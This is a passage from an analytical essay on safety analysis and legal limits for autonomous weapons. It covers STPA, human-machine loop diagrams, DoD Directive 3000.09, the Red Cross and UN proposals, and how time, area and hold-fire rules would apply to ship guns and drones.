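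A correct command can also fail on its way to the weapon, or equipment can act as if it had received a command nobody meant to give. The Patriot launch in April 2003 resembles the second case, if Hawley is right that the director wanted only to make the launchers ready. An analysis of the "ready" command could have led to the constraint that readying a launcher must never fire a missile at a track already on the screen without a separate confirmation. But that confirmation would take time, which matters if the track is a real missile.

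Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. Some of the comparisons involved a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Such blind tests are the right kind of evidence, but Leveson and Thomas are summarizing results for a method they develop and teach, and their handbook gives no figures for the tests.

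They also call the four types of unsafe command "provably complete", but that claim covers only the types. Engineers can consider all four for every command on their list and still leave a command off the list, or miss the situation in which a command becomes dangerous.

### Drawing the human's and the machine's loops side by side

STPA can identify a late order as dangerous without showing where the delay occurred. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), engineers at the British firm Synoptix, propose a method that could help. It builds on diagrams that other researchers published in 2022. Each diagram shows Boyd's four-stage loop twice, once for the person and once for the machine, with arrows wherever information passes between them. The two loops can run at very different speeds.

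The method has five steps. Engineers draw the loops, mark each arrow between person and machine, and compare each marked arrow with a general list of failures. They then adapt those failures to the system they are studying and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The list covers both sides. A person may use the machine's output as its designers intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. For the machine, the engineers ask six questions:

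- How often is its output acceptable?
- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does it give the same answer to the same input?
- Can a small change in the input greatly change the answer?
- Does it handle and report uncertainty properly?
- Does it still work near the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

In their example, an AI system at an imaginary airport suggests how to fit an unexpected landing into the schedule. A controller who cannot understand the suggestion in time may accept it blindly or start ignoring the system. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down Nathan White's aircraft may have done both. They fired at a track that the computer had labelled a missile and, according to Riggs's sources, ignored 15 such tracks the next day.

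Adding times to the diagram makes it more useful for weapons. Here is an invented engagement with the slower object, in which the computer plans to launch after 55 seconds:

| Seconds after detection | Computer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Decides that the track is hostile and displays the planned launch | Busy with another track |
| 30 | Keeps updating the track | Sees the warning |
| 42 | Keeps updating the track | Recognises a damaged friendly aircraft |
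| 47 | Keeps updating the track | Orders hold fire |
| 48 | Receives the order and cancels the launch | Checks that the launch has stopped |

The order arrives seven seconds before the planned launch. Suppose an engineer removes the computer's waiting time, so it launches after 35 seconds. The operator works as fast as before, but the order now arrives 13 seconds after launch. A test of the computer alone would show an improvement.

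The diagram also helps engineers think about information that changes while a person is using it. If the computer switches a track's label between "missile" and "unknown" every few seconds, the operator may act on an outdated label. Larwood and colleagues suggest damping such changes. For example, the computer could display a new label only after it has lasted three seconds. This would make the display steadier, but it would also delay a warning about a real missile by three seconds.

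The method is less developed than STPA. Larwood and colleagues say it is not exhaustive, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing a failure through the system. They also leave time-dependency to future work, so an engineer studying weapons would have to add the timing analysis. They have published a worked example for an imaginary airport but no test on a real weapon.

### Faults that neither method can find

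Both methods depend on what the engineers draw. An analysis of Jarrett's Phalanx gun might include the ship's own decoys but leave out chaff from Missouri, because Jarrett's designers did not control the other ship. A wider drawing could include both, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while a hundred can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers have to choose which combinations to examine, and an accident may come from one they thought harmless.

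Neither method estimates how likely an accident is. STPA analysts deliberately consider the worst case, which helps them find dangers but does not show whether automatic or manual mode is safer in a particular situation. To compare the two modes, a navy would need records of how often its equipment mislabels aircraft, how quickly crews notice, and how often its ships come under missile attack. If near misses go unreported, even a good analysis will be based on poor data.

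An enemy who studies the timing is even harder to account for. Leveson and Thomas tell engineers to ask whether an attacker could block, delay or fake each piece of information, so STPA can reveal some of these attacks. But the enemy can also react to the finished design. If the computer always waits 10 seconds for an IFF reply, the enemy can try to launch from close enough that the wait decides the outcome. If the crew holds fire when friendly jets are returning, the enemy can send a missile in behind them.

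A safety constraint can therefore create a weakness if the enemy learns of it. Removing the constraint, however, would let the same enemy try to provoke the ship into shooting down friendly aircraft. A navy could run exercises in which a separate team attacks the system and chooses when and from where. The team would find some of the gaps, especially if its attacks were less predictable than the Aegis tests of the 1980s, but a real enemy might still think of an attack the team had not tried.

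## Rules that limit how long and where a weapon may act alone

A government can impose safety constraints on every weapon its forces develop or use. The main American example is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. No other country had such a detailed policy at the time, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

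The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appeared in the department's policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

### Judgement, time and area

The directive's central rule requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who approves every shot exercises judgement, and so does a captain who decides in advance to put a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. This flexibility makes sense for the Phalanx, because nobody could approve each burst in time. But the directive sets no minimum, so an officer who glances at a target for a few seconds could also claim to have exercised judgement.

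Its rules on displays are more concrete. Operators must be able to see which actions they have to perform and which the system will. That could have helped the Patriot director near Karbala in 2003, whose order to ready the launchers caused two missiles to fire. The display must also show the system's status. If Gettysburg's display had shown that IFF was failing, the crew would have had less reason to fear an unlabelled track.

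Another rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

The directive leaves it to the commander to set the number of minutes or kilometres. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers for 30 minutes. If it has found nothing by then, it has to stop or request more time, and without a communications link it can only stop. But a six-hour search over a town would also comply with the rule if the commander intended it. The rule keeps a weapon within the commander's plan, whether or not the plan is wise. Other provisions require the commander to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

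The time and area rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A US drone that loses its link after the pilot locks on to a truck would be semi-autonomous. Harpy would count as autonomous because its operators choose a type of radar rather than a particular one, and a type of target does not qualify as a "specific target group" under the directive.

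### Testing for conditions that change

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. These tests must include a search for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears when parts interact.

Two other provisions address the kind of failure that occurred at Dhahran in 1991. Each service has to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. Keeping a Patriot battery in one place for 100 hours, when it was designed to move every few hours, would be such a change. Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Army had released corrected software nine days before the Scud hit Dhahran, but it did not reach the battery in time, so quick reprogramming would not have helped without faster delivery.

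The directive's standard for risk is "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than the lowest possible level, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. This standard is realistic, but the directive doesn't specify how many mistaken engagements would be acceptable.

Testing and monitoring also need staff. Directive 3000.09 ties AI in weapons to the Pentagon's wider responsible-AI strategy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a GAO study which found that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. Officials also told the auditors that AI weapons and projects did not always follow the responsible-AI guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Those guidelines are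 broader than the directive, so this does not prove that anyone broke the directive.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the design keeps the weapon within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They can do this years before an engagement, when a week's delay does little harm.

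Close-in guns do not need this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. They must still meet the rules on testing, human judgement, time and area.

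The exemption depends on the supervisor, who must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor could not react in time to stop a first mistaken burst from Phalanx, but could prevent a fifth. That seems tolerable for a gun with a range of a few kilometres, but harder to accept for long-range missiles. The directive does not define "local defense", so a battery like Patriot in automatic mode could plausibly qualify. A limit on range would make the exemption safer.

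A similar exemption covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The case for skipping the review is weaker here, because a slow response may result in the loss of only a machine.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Under a waiver, the weapon must still be tested, but senior officials don't have to check that the tests were good enough.

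### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the use of AI while preserving the chain of command. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy.

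Proposals differ on what the update should change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for tightening the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive could then cover targeting software like Maven, which fits the current version poorly. Such programs are worth reviewing, and there is usually time to do it, but the definition would have to exclude software that only displays a map.

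Congress may also act. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the rules became law, a defense secretary could not rewrite them alone.

### The Red Cross limits and the UN experts' text

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For all other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They would also restrict use to certain situations, such as those where no civilians are present, and require supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

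The limits the Red Cross wants have a different purpose from those in the American directive. They are meant to be tight enough for a person to judge the particular attack, so a six-hour search over a town would probably exceed them even if the commander had planned it. A Phalanx gun on a warship at sea would mostly stay within them, since it shoots at missiles a short distance away with few civilians nearby.

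The limits also protect people in different ways. A ban on using such weapons near civilians would have saved the three civilians at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, if Russia had obeyed it, but an area limit would not have, because the operators sent the drone there on purpose. A limit on scale would cap the number of attacks. If the Phalanx on El Paso had needed a new order after each burst, it would not have fired again at the falling drone and hit Iwo Jima. However, the same cap would delay a second burst at a real missile that had survived the first.

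The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. In 2023, its group of government experts agreed by consensus that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. These limits are nearly the same as the Red Cross's, but the text is not binding, and each state decides when limits are necessary.

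Governments describe human control in similarly loose terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both phrases, like the American one, leave a commander to decide what is appropriate.

In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that its longer draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. The group adopted a report a year later. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes the report as heavily watered down and blames American and Russian objections.

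### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. One proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

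According to Løvold, supporters kept weakening the text to try to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 they were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

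JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding. The conference therefore created no new limit on how long or where a weapon may act alone. States that want one could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto, but it would bind Russia only if Russia joined.

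### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* in December 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

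In November 2024, by contrast, both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was not a treaty either, but it covered one clearly defined decision, and each side could quote the other's words. "Human control" of AI more broadly could mean approving every shot or switching a gun to automatic mode for a month, so even a signed version of the 2026 wording would have settled little about any particular engagement.

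### Five rules applied to a gun and a drone

A rule helps only if it adds slack where someone, or the weapon itself, can use it. The table applies five kinds of rule to a close-in gun on a ship under missile attack and to an attack drone whose link has failed after lock-on.

| Rule | Slack it restores | Gun defending a ship | Drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A set moment for a fresh decision | Limits the hours in automatic mode, not the burst | Works through an onboard timer |
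| Area limit | Distance from people the weapon might hit by mistake | Can block some directions of fire | Works if the drone knows where it is |
| Default to hold fire | Time to resolve a doubt | Suits quiet periods, but may lose the ship in an attack | Usually costs a drone and a missed target |
| Required approval | A person's chance to notice an error | Too slow once the missile is close | Possible only before the link fails |
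| Way to stop | A chance to correct an error after the start | Works between bursts | Out of the pilot's reach |

A time limit reduces the number of friendly aircraft that fly through the gun's engagement area while it is in automatic mode. Suppose one flies through every 10 hours on average. If the gun stays in automatic mode all day, an average of 2.4 will fly through in that time. If the captain has to renew the order every 30 minutes and lets it lapse after the first half-hour, the average falls to 0.05. The gun is just as dangerous to any aircraft that arrives during that half-hour.

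A drone's time limit for acting alone could start when its link fails. At 27.5 metres a second, a drone with a 20-second limit can finish an attack on a stationary target from up to 550 metres away. A portable jammer typically reaches 200 or 300 metres, so it would not stop the attack. But if the link fails 2,000 metres from the target, the drone needs 73 seconds and must abort, so a wide-area jammer could stop it. The limit keeps most of the military benefit of onboard guidance while preventing the longest unsupervised attacks.

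An area limit would work well when the target is a truck that drives away. If the drone may strike only within 300 metres of where the truck was at lock-on, a truck travelling away at 10 metres a second leaves the permitted circle after 30 seconds, and the drone would not follow it into a market. The limit does not protect a pedestrian who walks into the circle, and jamming of satellite navigation could prevent the drone from locating the circle accurately.

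A ship's computer can block fire towards a friendly vessel. From Jarrett, two to three nautical miles away, the roughly 270-metre Missouri took up about three or four degrees of the horizon. Blocking 10 degrees would have protected it and left 97 percent of the horizon open. The computer would have to keep moving the blocked sector as the ships moved, and the weapon could not fire at a missile coming from that direction.

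Whether a weapon should hold fire by default depends on what happens if it does nothing. In 1987 the USS Stark's gun stayed in standby, and two missiles killed 37 sailors. When a drone abandons an attack, its owner normally loses a cheap aircraft and the chance to hit that target, though the target might be a rocket launcher about to fire. Holding fire is therefore a much better default for the drone than for the ship's gun. The drone still carries explosives after it abandons an attack, so it also needs a safe way to end its flight. Designers could have it disarm its warhead or fly to a field that the pilot chose beforehand.

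Requiring approval can fail on both weapons. The gun's operator can communicate with the gun but may have no time to approve, while the drone's pilot may have plenty of time but can't communicate with the drone. For both, the useful approval comes earlier, when the captain chooses the gun's mode or the pilot selects the drone's target.

A stop button has the same limits, and who controls it also matters. NSPM-11 instructs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had taken coercive action earlier in 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. It makes sense to prevent a supplier from switching off a ship's defences during an attack, but if suppliers cannot impose limits, the armed forces'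 own rules become more important.

### Delay, rivals and predictable weapons

Military critics can fairly object that delay also kills people, as the Air Force's permission rule for Patriot might have done in 2003 if Iraq had fired more missiles. A rule designed for drones over a city should not apply to a ship with a missile six seconds away.

Their other objection is that a rival may ignore the rules. Suppose one side's drones abandon their attacks 20 seconds after losing contact, and half of them lose contact more than 20 seconds before they would reach their targets. That side needs twice as many drones to hit the same number of targets. An enemy whose drones always continue gains an advantage, which it can increase by buying more wide-area jammers.

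Many limits, however, help a commander even if the enemy has none, because the commander needs to know when and where friendly weapons will stop attacking. If a Harpy with six hours' endurance takes off at 8 a.m., it may strike a radar until 2 p.m. Soldiers who capture the area at noon and switch on a similar radar could become its next target. If the search is set to end at 11:30, they can move in without that risk.

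Military self-interest alone will not always be enough reason to accept these rules. When a drone aborts its mission because of jamming, civilians may get most of the benefit while the side that launched it bears most of the loss. A commander might still accept a rule that requires this, either to obey the law or to avoid killing bystanders.

Commanders may also worry that an enemy will exploit a predictable weapon, as UNIDIR noted in 2016. But a weapon can be more predictable to its owner than to the enemy. For example, if a drone's timer varied at random between 15 and 25 seconds, its commander would know that no attack could continue for more than 25 seconds after the link failed, but the enemy could not tell exactly when a particular drone would turn away.

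A treaty would need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone's timer is set to 20 seconds or 20 minutes, and its owner can change the setting after the inspection. Wreckage sometimes provides evidence, as it did after the attacks on Zaporizhzhia, but a state that wanted to hide a breach could encrypt its drones' software.
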